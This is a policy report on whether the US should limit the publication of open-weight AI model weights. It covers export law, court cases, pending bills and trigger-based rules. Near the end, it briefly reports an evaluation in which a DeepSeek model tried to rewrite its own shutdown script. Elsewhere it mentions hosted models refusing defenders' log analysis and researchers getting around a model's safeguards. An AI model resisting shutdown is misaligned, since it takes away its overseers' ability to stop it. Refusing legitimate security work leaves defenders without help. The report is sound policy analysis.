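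Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

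The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect from those models, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

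The models had no safety classifiers running, which makes the trial more relevant to open weights, but it is less relevant to a decision in December 2026 because the models are old. Most were from the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation, and GPT-5 became available partway through. Open-weight models trail closed ones by three to eight months, so the best of them are now ahead of every model in the trial in general ability.

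Whether newer models would help novices more depends on why the older ones did not help. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, and Hong and colleagues noted that a newer biology system had already reduced them. Other difficulties were physical. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells and a written answer cannot. A more capable model might not remove those difficulties, though one that could watch the user work might.

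The participants were also beginners with four hours of training in using AI, so the trial shows little about a skilled biologist who can recognise a bad answer. They only had to do separate tasks in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate. An official could test a new open-weight model by removing its refusals and repeating the trial with it, but the eight weeks of laboratory work would take up nearly all of the two-month delay in the calculation above, before anyone had analysed the results.

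The trial should not reassure anyone about hacking, because a person who wants to make a virus has to do the work by hand, whereas the models in the Zero Energy test did the whole job themselves.

### Harm outside the laboratory

The limits under discussion poorly match the harms recorded so far. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models considerably increase the risk of fake sexual images of real people, but the image models used to make them need far less training compute than a frontier language model, so a limit starting at 10^26 FLOP would not cover them. A release limit would not have prevented the serious intrusion at Hugging Face either, because it came from an experimental OpenAI model whose weights were not public.

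This record probably understates the misuse of open weights. Hosted providers can report on the criminals they ban, but nobody sees what people do with a model on their own machines. Investigators of an attack often cannot tell which model the attacker used, as Hugging Face could not at first. The lack of known cases therefore does not prove that open weights are safe, but a limit would still rest mainly on tests and forecasts rather than on damage that open language models have already done.

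### Defenders and researchers

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the best-documented example of what defenders can do with open weights. The attacker got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and carried out thousands of actions. Hugging Face's staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The hosted models they tried first refused the work, so they ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days. The analysis did not send the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company's systems.

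The company advised other defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves. It added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. That would not help a small firm that applied for approval during an attack, or one that could not send stolen credentials to another company.

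GLM-5.2 is Chinese, so a US limit would not have affected this response, and the model would still be available after a closure. It was good enough despite being months behind the closed frontier. Defenders can often manage with a model that isn't the best, since reading a log is easier than inventing an attack. But the gap could widen if Chinese laboratories stopped releasing weights and Washington blocked American replacements. Defenders might then be using a two-year-old model against attackers who had stolen a new one or jailbroken a hosted one.

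Open weights also help outside researchers because, as CSET noted, anyone can inspect and alter the model, which lets more people take part in research. Someone with only hosted access can study a model's answers but not the calculations that produce them, and the provider can change the model halfway through a study. O'Brien and colleagues needed weights to test whether safeguards survive tampering, but they used models of 6.9 billion parameters that they had trained themselves. A limit on only the largest models would not affect most work of this kind, but researchers could not independently check whether the results hold for those models.

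### Fewer suppliers

The three companies with the strongest models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, already keep them on their own servers, so a release limit would affect them little. It would mainly restrict companies a few months behind, such as Amazon, which publish weights partly to win customers from the leaders. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that open weights protect customers from being locked into one provider and let them own the improvements they make. Without new open models, a business that disliked its provider's prices or rules could switch only to one of a few other hosted services.

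In its July statement denying that it wants a ban, Anthropic called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. On that view, officials should limit only models with dangerous abilities, and most open models would stay public. Whoever decides which abilities are dangerous would have great influence over competition, which is a reason to give the decision to testers who do not work for a rival.

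### Allies and hosted American services

Foreign governments also worry that Washington could cut off a hosted American service, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quoted Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, as saying that calls were already growing for AI sovereignty, a country's control over how its people and institutions build, use and govern AI. Khan expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open weights as a result, "at least on the margin". In February, before the June order, Lawfare (2026) described countries developing their own AI in case Washington restricted access or used their dependence as leverage.

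Many of these national projects build on existing open-weight models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts 50 government-backed language model projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclose how they build their models, 23 use an existing open-weight model for at least some of the work.

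In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described Beijing's draft export controls as a possible shift away from open weights, with implications for AI sovereignty. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that a Chinese cut-off could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than China's own industry. If the US then limited open-weight releases, a ministry in an allied country that wanted the newest model would have to rent it from an American or Chinese company, or hope that a developer such as Mistral could keep up.

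This objection is strong against a broad limit and weaker against a narrow one. A project that adapts a model to a national language probably doesn't need a frontier model, and the weights it has already downloaded will keep working. Allies would also gain something from a limit, because a criminal with a powerful American model could attack a hospital in Germany as easily as one in Ohio. But allies would have no vote on where Washington set the threshold. American developers could reduce the dependence by installing their best models on allied governments' own servers under contract, though each installation would be another place where someone could steal the weights.

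### Publishing with conditions

*Beyond the Binary* recommends tiers of openness based on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. DeepSeek's release policy is similar, but a US rule would not leave the final decision to the developer. Under such a rule, a developer whose model failed an assessment could offer hosted access, remove the dangerous ability or wait.

*Deep Ignorance* is the best evidence that developers can remove one kind of dangerous ability. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the model's training text instead of teaching the finished model to refuse. A program searched for terms linked to hazardous biology, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training run. Filtering with the classifier added less than 1% to the computation required.

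The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge and no worse on unrelated tests. These results held after 300 million tokens of further training on biology text meant to restore the knowledge, more than ten times as much as the earlier safeguards withstood.

The result has two important limits. Filtering removes what a model remembers, but the models could still use hazardous information that somebody supplied, for instance through a search tool. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a larger model may be able to work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering would also remove knowledge that biologists find useful, though they could supply the missing documents themselves.

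Filtering is likely to work less well for hacking. A model can lack facts about a pathogen and still be good at chemistry homework, but finding flaws in programs takes the same skills as writing and repairing them. Moonshot filtered hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, so developers can reduce the ability to some extent. Removing it completely might make the model worse at programming, which many customers pay for, and would leave defenders without the skill they wanted.

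A delay works better against hacking risks. A developer could give security teams hosted access to a new model so they can find and repair flaws, then publish the weights some months later. Anthropic took the first of these steps when it gave a small group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos. Software companies can repair many flaws during the delay, but some hospitals and factories would still be running unpatched versions when the weights came out.

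## US legal routes to a limit on releases

In December 2026, no federal law required an American developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights. The federal government had export rules, which mostly did not cover published files, and there were voluntary agreements that some companies had joined. Members of Congress had proposed several stronger laws, which would have to survive a free speech challenge.

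### The exclusion for published technology

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control exports of items with both civilian and military uses. Section 734.7 excludes published technology and software from the regulations, and posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it. Open weights on Hugging Face are published in this sense, so someone in Beijing can download them without any American having exported a controlled item.

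For private weights, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving a foreign national access probably counts as a "release" of technology, which the law treats as an export. But an export needs a licence only if a control covers the item, and the administration removed the category that would have covered closed weights when it rescinded the diffusion framework in May 2025. If Commerce restored that category and left the exclusion for published weights alone, American rules would be stricter on private transfers than on public posting, as China's draft rules are.

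Commerce has made exceptions to the exclusion before. It kept controls on published encryption software in the 1990s, and since 2020 it has controlled some gun-making files posted online in a form that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly. The gun exception is the closer precedent for weights because it applies to files that work as instructions for a machine. Commerce could probably add an exception for weights above a certain capability level without a new law.

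The exception would have to apply before the developer uploads the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints. For an American model, the obvious chokepoint is before release, when one company under US law holds every copy.

### The June 2026 directive

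On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) call this requirement the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it.

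The government imposed the controls after a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were equally capable. Critics of open-weight limits make the same kind of argument about Chinese models. The government lifted the controls after less than three weeks, though it is unclear whether Anthropic's argument persuaded it. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5. The government at first cleared Mythos 5 only for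 US organisations.

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet it covered all foreign nationals. Harvard Law Review doubts that hosted access is an export, because a user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation. But the regulations exempt compiled programs from the rule on releases to foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can work back from them to the source code.

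This weakness would disappear if Commerce sent such a letter to a developer that planned to publish weights, since an upload transfers the model itself. The developer would argue that the weights were about to become published technology, which the EAR does not cover, and it is unsettled which side would win. A letter that arrived after the upload would achieve nothing, so BIS would have to learn of each release in advance and act on it separately. Anthropic objected to being regulated this way, although it supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

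The shutdown also gave foreign suppliers a selling point. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the next day. Rio de Janeiro's city government then released a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Japan's Sakana promoted its own as offering frontier ability "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to the directive. But training a model takes longer than two days, so the directive probably affected when these models were released and how they were marketed more than whether they were released at all.

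### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on testing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The programme therefore can't be used to require a licence for open-weight releases, but the order doesn't change Commerce's export powers.

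Even for hosted models, "voluntary" has been a loose description. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says OpenAI planned a broad launch for GPT-5.6 but began with a small group of partners at the government's request, then launched broadly after officials approved it in July. OpenAI could admit customers in stages because it ran the model on its own servers. A developer publishing weights could meet such a request only by postponing the upload.

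The administration finalised the framework in August but has not released it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders do not know which models it covers, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The press has reported that American open-weight models are exempt, but developers cannot check this against the text.

In September the White House also reached a "Joint Commitment" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Meta and Nvidia publish weights, so the audits could cover some open models. Amazon, which publishes Ergo, is not one of the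 six.

### Foreign availability

US export law lets a company argue, with evidence, that a control is pointless because the same kind of item is available elsewhere. Under Part 768 of the EAR, foreign availability exists when a country can in fact get a comparable item from a non-US source in quantities large enough to make the US control ineffective. If Commerce agrees that this is the case, it should drop the control, unless the President decides that doing so would harm national security. If the President keeps the control, the government must negotiate with the supplying countries to remove the alternative. The control can stay for six months during the talks, or for up to eighteen if they are making progress.

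No developer could use Part 768 for weights today, because it applies to controls imposed for national security reasons and there is no such control on weights. If Commerce created one, Chinese models would be the obvious evidence against it. Chinese closure would change only part of that evidence:

| Part 768 question | Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro a year after a closure |
|---|---|---|
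| Can people actually get it? | Yes | Yes, from existing copies |
| Does it come from outside the US? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there enough of it? | Yes, because copying is nearly free | Yes |
| Is it comparable to the American model? | Yes for Amazon's Ergo | Probably not for a new American model |

The objection would therefore weaken gradually. In the earlier example, after about a year without new Chinese weights, a new American model like Ergo could handle tasks about five times as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro could. A lawyer would struggle to argue that the two were comparable. Closure would also achieve the aim of the negotiations in Part 768 without Washington having to offer anything in return.

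The test depends on which country the control is meant to affect, though. The Chinese military would still have access to closed Chinese models, so an American control aimed at the People's Liberation Army would face nearly the same objection. The objection would be weaker for a control meant to keep weights out of Russia or Iran. Part 768 fits criminal gangs badly because it was written with the military potential of countries in mind.

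The idea also appears in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, in which Congress stated that one country's controls are generally less effective when foreign sources widely offer the same item. When agencies identify emerging technologies to control, they must consider how far other countries have developed them and whether a control would limit their spread. Commerce cited the section on emerging technologies in its letter to Anthropic. If it used that section to restrict open weights, it would have to consider Chinese models but could still impose the restriction.

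### The encryption precedent

Critics of controls on weights often point to past export controls on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the State Department classed strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could easily export mass-market programs only if they used short keys, typically 40 bits, which allow about a trillion combinations. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found one such key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers.

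Foreign customers had other options. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American software also spread abroad, including Phil Zimmermann's program PGP soon after its release in 1991. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case. In 1997 PGP's supporters exported a newer version as printed books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer.

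Foreign availability still did not work as a legal objection. When President Clinton moved most encryption from the State Department's list to Commerce's in November 1996, he also ordered that the foreign availability rules not apply to it. He reasoned that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that a court could not examine the facts without exposing secrets. A president could also set those rules aside for model weights.

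The controls also faced a court challenge from Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The department said he did, and at first said the same about a paper explaining the program. Bernstein sued in 1995. In May 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled, two to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and did not provide for proper court review. The full court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before that happened, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

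In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail encryption with keys of any length after a single review, and let programmers post open-source encryption code online if they sent the government the web address. Foreign competition was one reason, because it made the controls harder to defend, though not illegal. Software companies were also lobbying hard, a majority of the House had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the rules, and the government was at risk of losing in court.

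The supply of Chinese open weights would be easier to cut off than the foreign supply of encryption software was. Any competent programmer could write encryption software from published mathematics, so no single government could have stopped it. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing, and only a handful of Chinese laboratories publish competitive ones, so Beijing could stop their releases with one order.

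Encryption also ages more slowly than AI models. Foreign companies were already selling Triple DES, a strong method, in the 1990s, and US standards officials accepted it until the end of 2023, whereas a year-old model is far behind new ones. PGP's supporters printed its code, but printing the weights of Kimi K3 would take nearly two billion pages. Anyone could still carry the weights abroad on a few hard drives.

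The harms also differ. Officials feared encryption mainly because it would stop them reading other people's messages. A model can break into a network itself, as the British tests showed, although defenders also need strong models. The history of encryption is therefore good evidence against limits while several Chinese laboratories are publishing, but it would be much weaker evidence about new models after a closure.

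### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and the *Bernstein* judges thought this protection covered source code, because programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. They stressed that they were not calling all software expressive. It is harder to argue that weights are protected, because people don't learn a developer's ideas by reading a model's 2.8 trillion numbers.

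Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that no such right exists because weights mainly function as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. A restriction would then face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means available. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It accepts that a law about weights could violate the First Amendment, but points out that a chatbot can express an opinion that neither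 its user nor anyone at its developer holds, which is hard to describe as one person communicating with another.

The functional view seems stronger for a limit based on what a model can do. A rule against publishing models that write working exploits targets the exploits rather than opinions, unlike a rule against models that criticise the President. That difference would matter a great deal to a court, even if it considered weights to be speech.

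How much Chinese models matter depends on the standard a court applies. If weights are not speech, the government needs only a rational basis for the rule, and a judge would give little weight to foreign substitutes. If the rule affects speech but targets what the weights do, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. Under *Turner Broadcasting* (1994), the government must then show that the harm is real and that the rule will relieve it "in a direct and material way". As long as a criminal can download an equally good model from Moonshot, an American developer can argue that the rule restricts its speech without preventing any attacks. If Chinese labs stopped releasing weights, the government would have a better answer, because the developer could no longer name an equivalent model. The availability of Chinese models would matter even more under strict scrutiny.

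Judges may still uphold a rule that works badly. In 2000, film studios sued people distributing DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. The defendants argued that a court order would be futile because copies were already all over the internet. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, said this troubled him but ordered the defendants to stop, and an appeals court upheld the order.

A licensing scheme also raises the problem of prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and give prompt access to a judge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections even so. These protections would place little burden on the government. A firm deadline would also limit how long researchers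 and businesses had to wait for a safe model. A confidential letter like the one to Anthropic would have neither a deadline nor a published standard.

### Bills before Congress in December 2026

Three bills on frontier models were on the table in early December, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in how much a developer would have to do before a release:

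| Proposal | Who tests | Before a release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Independent organisations | The developer needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal standards, but the government can block dangerous models |

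If these rules covered weights, MONITOR would be the closest to a licence for publishing them. SAFE would involve officials earlier, since they would test models before a company used them even internally. The Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to apply, and a Chinese closure could begin and end in that time.

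A 2025 bill was more explicit about open models. According to Biometric Update, it would ban deploying a model above a high compute threshold, "including open-source release", unless the developer takes part in a federal evaluation programme. The Energy Secretary could propose a new threshold, but Congress would have to approve it, so the rule might cover many ordinary models as training became cheaper.

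*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. In the text that Lori Trahan's office (2026) published, the definition of catastrophic risk excluded information that people could already find in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". Under this narrow availability test, a textbook or website would count, but the Chinese model Kimi would not, because it is a foundation model. Whether Chinese laboratories released their models would therefore not affect whether an American model posed a catastrophic risk under the bill. The test also covers only information, so it would not help a developer whose model could carry out an attack by itself.

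Other proposals show how unsettled Congress is. A House bill unveiled in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A draft by Senate negotiators would let the government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Senate draft would override state AI laws, while none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because they lower costs (Dille (2026), *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

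Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

Congress could also choose a rule less strict than a licence. Under mandatory testing, a developer would have to submit a model but could publish it if the tests found nothing serious. A regulator could also require staged release, giving security teams hosted access before the weights are published. Just Security recommends a similar approach in place of export controls, in which the risk of each model is assessed and the form of release is chosen to match.

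As Tech Policy Press argues, a mandatory review has no force unless the government can also ban models that fail. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that people share published weights around the world "in minutes". That is a serious problem for a ban on weights that are already public, but it matters much less for a rule that stops an American company from uploading them in the first place.

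### Restrictions on Chinese models

After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, officials considered measures based on where a model came from. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists an emergency declaration to restrict transactions involving Chinese models, along with the procurement limits, warnings and disclosure rules mentioned earlier. Some officials even suggested export controls on what American companies bring in from abroad. None of these measures would have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo.

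The main complaint was theft. Officials accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 was unlikely to have had much influence, given the dates. An American company with a real claim of this kind can take it to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing goods from the US market. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points out that the government's allegations concerned fraudulent API accounts and smuggled chips, which are separate problems from open weights.

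The President has more existing authority over foreign technology used in the United States than over American technology published worldwide. Harvard Law Review notes that a 2019 order on foreign adversaries' information technology was designed for imports. The order therefore suits a Chinese model better than an American one. An emergency declaration could conflict with the Berman Amendment, which bars the President from using emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials". Federal judges relied on that amendment in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Weights might also qualify as informational materials, especially if a court accepted that they were speech.

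Congress has also looked for ways to favour American models without a ban. A bill that advanced in September would promote US open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

Just Security proposes replacing restrictions based on origin with one safety test for every capable model sold or used in the United States, open or closed. China already has a similar rule, though its tests centre on political content. Developers there must file their models with the internet regulator before offering them to the public, and Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 had done so by the end of 2025. A common US test would limit what American developers could release and which Chinese models could enter the US market.

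Such a test would be easier to enforce if China's frontier models were closed. If a Chinese company refused testing, Washington could block its hosted service, but it cannot block weights that people have already copied.

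## Policies that change when foreign releases change

The supply of Chinese weights could change within a few months, while a law on releases might stay in force for years. Congress or the Commerce Department could address this with a trigger-based policy, which tightens or loosens, automatically or after a review, when a stated outside condition changes. American unemployment insurance already works this way. Extra weeks of benefits become available when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level and stop when the rate falls.

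A trigger has six parts: the condition officials watch, how they measure it, who declares that it has been met, the delay before action, the action itself, and a way to reverse it. Without the last part, a rule could become permanent because of one bad quarter.

### The 2024 commerce report

In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) finished a study of open weights. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considered restricting the weights of powerful models, promoting openness, and a middle course of continuous evaluation. NTIA chose the middle course and advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time". The government would collect and evaluate evidence, act on the results, and keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later. FedScoop reported that this could include compulsory audits and "benchmarks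 and definitions for monitoring and potential action".

NTIA left the trigger for others to define. It gave no figure, date or responsible office, so when DeepSeek published R1 six months later, nobody could say whether the advice called for a restriction. The vagueness had one advantage, since any benchmark chosen in 2024 would have been obsolete by 2026, but it also let officials wait indefinitely while still following the advice.

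### The 2025 diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained on 10^26 operations or more. Officials would normally refuse licences for destinations outside 18 allied countries and territories. The bureau set the threshold that high partly because weaker models were already available from foreign sources. It did not restrict published weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained on that much compute, and it judged that "for now" the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks.

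The bureau also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open-weight model, because anyone who wanted to misuse AI could download the open model instead of stealing a worse one. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, and the Energy Department would judge which models were weaker, using a combination of common benchmarks. An exporter could classify its own model from their guidance or ask the bureau for a ruling.

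This exemption would have adjusted automatically, without any official having to announce that China had stopped releasing its frontier models openly. Each stronger open release, from any country, would have freed more American closed models from the licence requirement. If open releases had stopped, the exemption threshold would have stayed the same, and more new closed models would have exceeded it and needed licences.

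Closure would have affected Chinese models too. The bureau claimed authority over closed weights that a foreign developer had trained on chips subject to US export rules. A Chinese laboratory that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips could have published the weights without a licence, but would have needed an American licence to install them privately in Singapore. That requirement would have been difficult to enforce.

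Any policy that copies the exemption should reword it, because the bureau's explanation and the binding text can give opposite answers. The explanation exempts closed models less powerful than the best open one. The binding text exempts models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open one. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot published in January 2026, at 148.2 on its capabilities index, and xAI's closed model Grok 4 at 147.4. It estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and, more speculatively, that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26, about 86 times as many. Under the explanation, Grok 4 would have needed no licence once Kimi K2.5 was out. Under the binding text, Grok 4 would still have needed one if 5.8 × 10^24 operations are enough to reach that level of ability, because the exemption would then cover only models trained with fewer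 operations than that, which the rule never controlled.

Washington rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so nobody had to resolve this and the exemption has no track record. Cheung and Wang wrote in August 2026 that nothing had replaced the rule.

### China's rank test and DeepSeek's tiers

China's draft export controls and DeepSeek's release policy also judge a model against its rivals. The draft restricts any model that ranks in the global top ten, and that rank depends on closed models as well as open ones. When Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, at least eleven closed American models scored higher on Epoch AI's index than the best open-weight model. If every version counts separately, that open-weight model ranked twelfth at best and would have escaped the restriction, but if each company counts once, it ranked about fifth and would have been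 restricted. An American version of this test would give nearly the same results if Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, because withholding a model's weights does not change its rank.

DeepSeek's tiers would change with foreign releases, because they depend on the strongest model that people can download. Anyone who copied them should also copy DeepSeek's practice of testing models without the hosted service's safeguards. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a Concordia AI evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without those safeguards and 12% with them.

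However, a company can withdraw a voluntary trigger. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) ("DeepSeek states for the first time when it will not open its weights") reported on 4 December that the policy document was no longer on DeepSeek's website, a day after it appeared. It is unclear whether DeepSeek has dropped the policy or only removed the page.

| Part | Commerce report, 2024 | Diffusion rule, 2025 | China's draft, 2026 | DeepSeek's policy, 2026 |
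|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Evidence of risk | Ability of the best published model | Place in the global top ten | Ability of the best open and closed models |
| Measurement | Left for later | Combined benchmarks | No named ranking | Tests in each risk area |
| Who decides | Federal government | Exporter, with official guidance | Exporter, then the ministry | Company committee |
| Action | Possible restrictions | Licence for closed weights | Licence for export | Extra analysis, approval or refusal |
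| Way back | Not stated | Exemption widens as open models improve | Model falls out of the top ten | Lower tier as open models improve |

### A worked example

The following design is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are choices that officials could make differently.

| Part | Design |
|---|---|
| Condition | For two calendar quarters in a row, no developer outside the United States publishes weights within six months (183 days) of the closed frontier |
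| Measurement | Days from the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score to the day the weights come out |
| Who decides | CAISI reports the figure, and the Commerce Secretary confirms it |
| Delay | 30 days after the second quarter ends |
| Action | An American developer must submit a model for a 30-day government test before publishing it, if it beats every non-US downloadable model at hacking or biology with its refusals removed |
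| Way back | The requirement ends when a non-US developer publishes weights inside the six-month limit |

Raschka uses the same measurement. Most estimates of the general lag are between two and four months, so a healthy supply should usually meet a six-month limit, although estimates are longer for hacking or on private tests.

Raschka plotted the whole period on one index and stated the lags for R1, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The other figures below were calculated the same way from the scores and dates in Epoch AI's table, which uses a different index. They ignore the margins of error, so each could be off by several weeks.

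| Quarter | Leading non-US release | Days behind | Inside the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 130 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | DeepSeek R1, May update | Under 183 | Yes |
| July–September 2025 | Qwen3-235B | 100 | Yes |
| October–December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 204 | No |
| January–March 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 173 | Yes |
| April–June 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 153 | Yes |
| July–September 2026 | Kimi K3 | 95 | Yes |
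| October–December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 | Yes |

The R1 update has no exact figure because it almost tied with OpenAI's o3-mini, which was four months older.

On these numbers, the trigger would never have fired, but it came close. The last quarter of 2025 was a miss, and Kimi K2.5 prevented a second miss with ten days to spare. If Moonshot had needed two more weeks, the trigger would have fired at the end of March 2026. With a limit of four or five months, it would have fired on that date even without that delay.

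That would have been a false alarm about closure, because Moonshot and Z.ai were both publishing their best models that winter. Chinese open models had hardly improved, rising from 145.8 on Epoch AI's index in July 2025 to 146.5 in December. A test based on distance from the frontier cannot distinguish labs that are withholding models from labs whose progress has slowed.

The mistake would probably have had very little effect. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of the best American open-weight models of the time, scored 140.8, while Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2. Few if any American releases would have outperformed every foreign model available for download, so few would have needed the test.

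### How late it would be after a real closure

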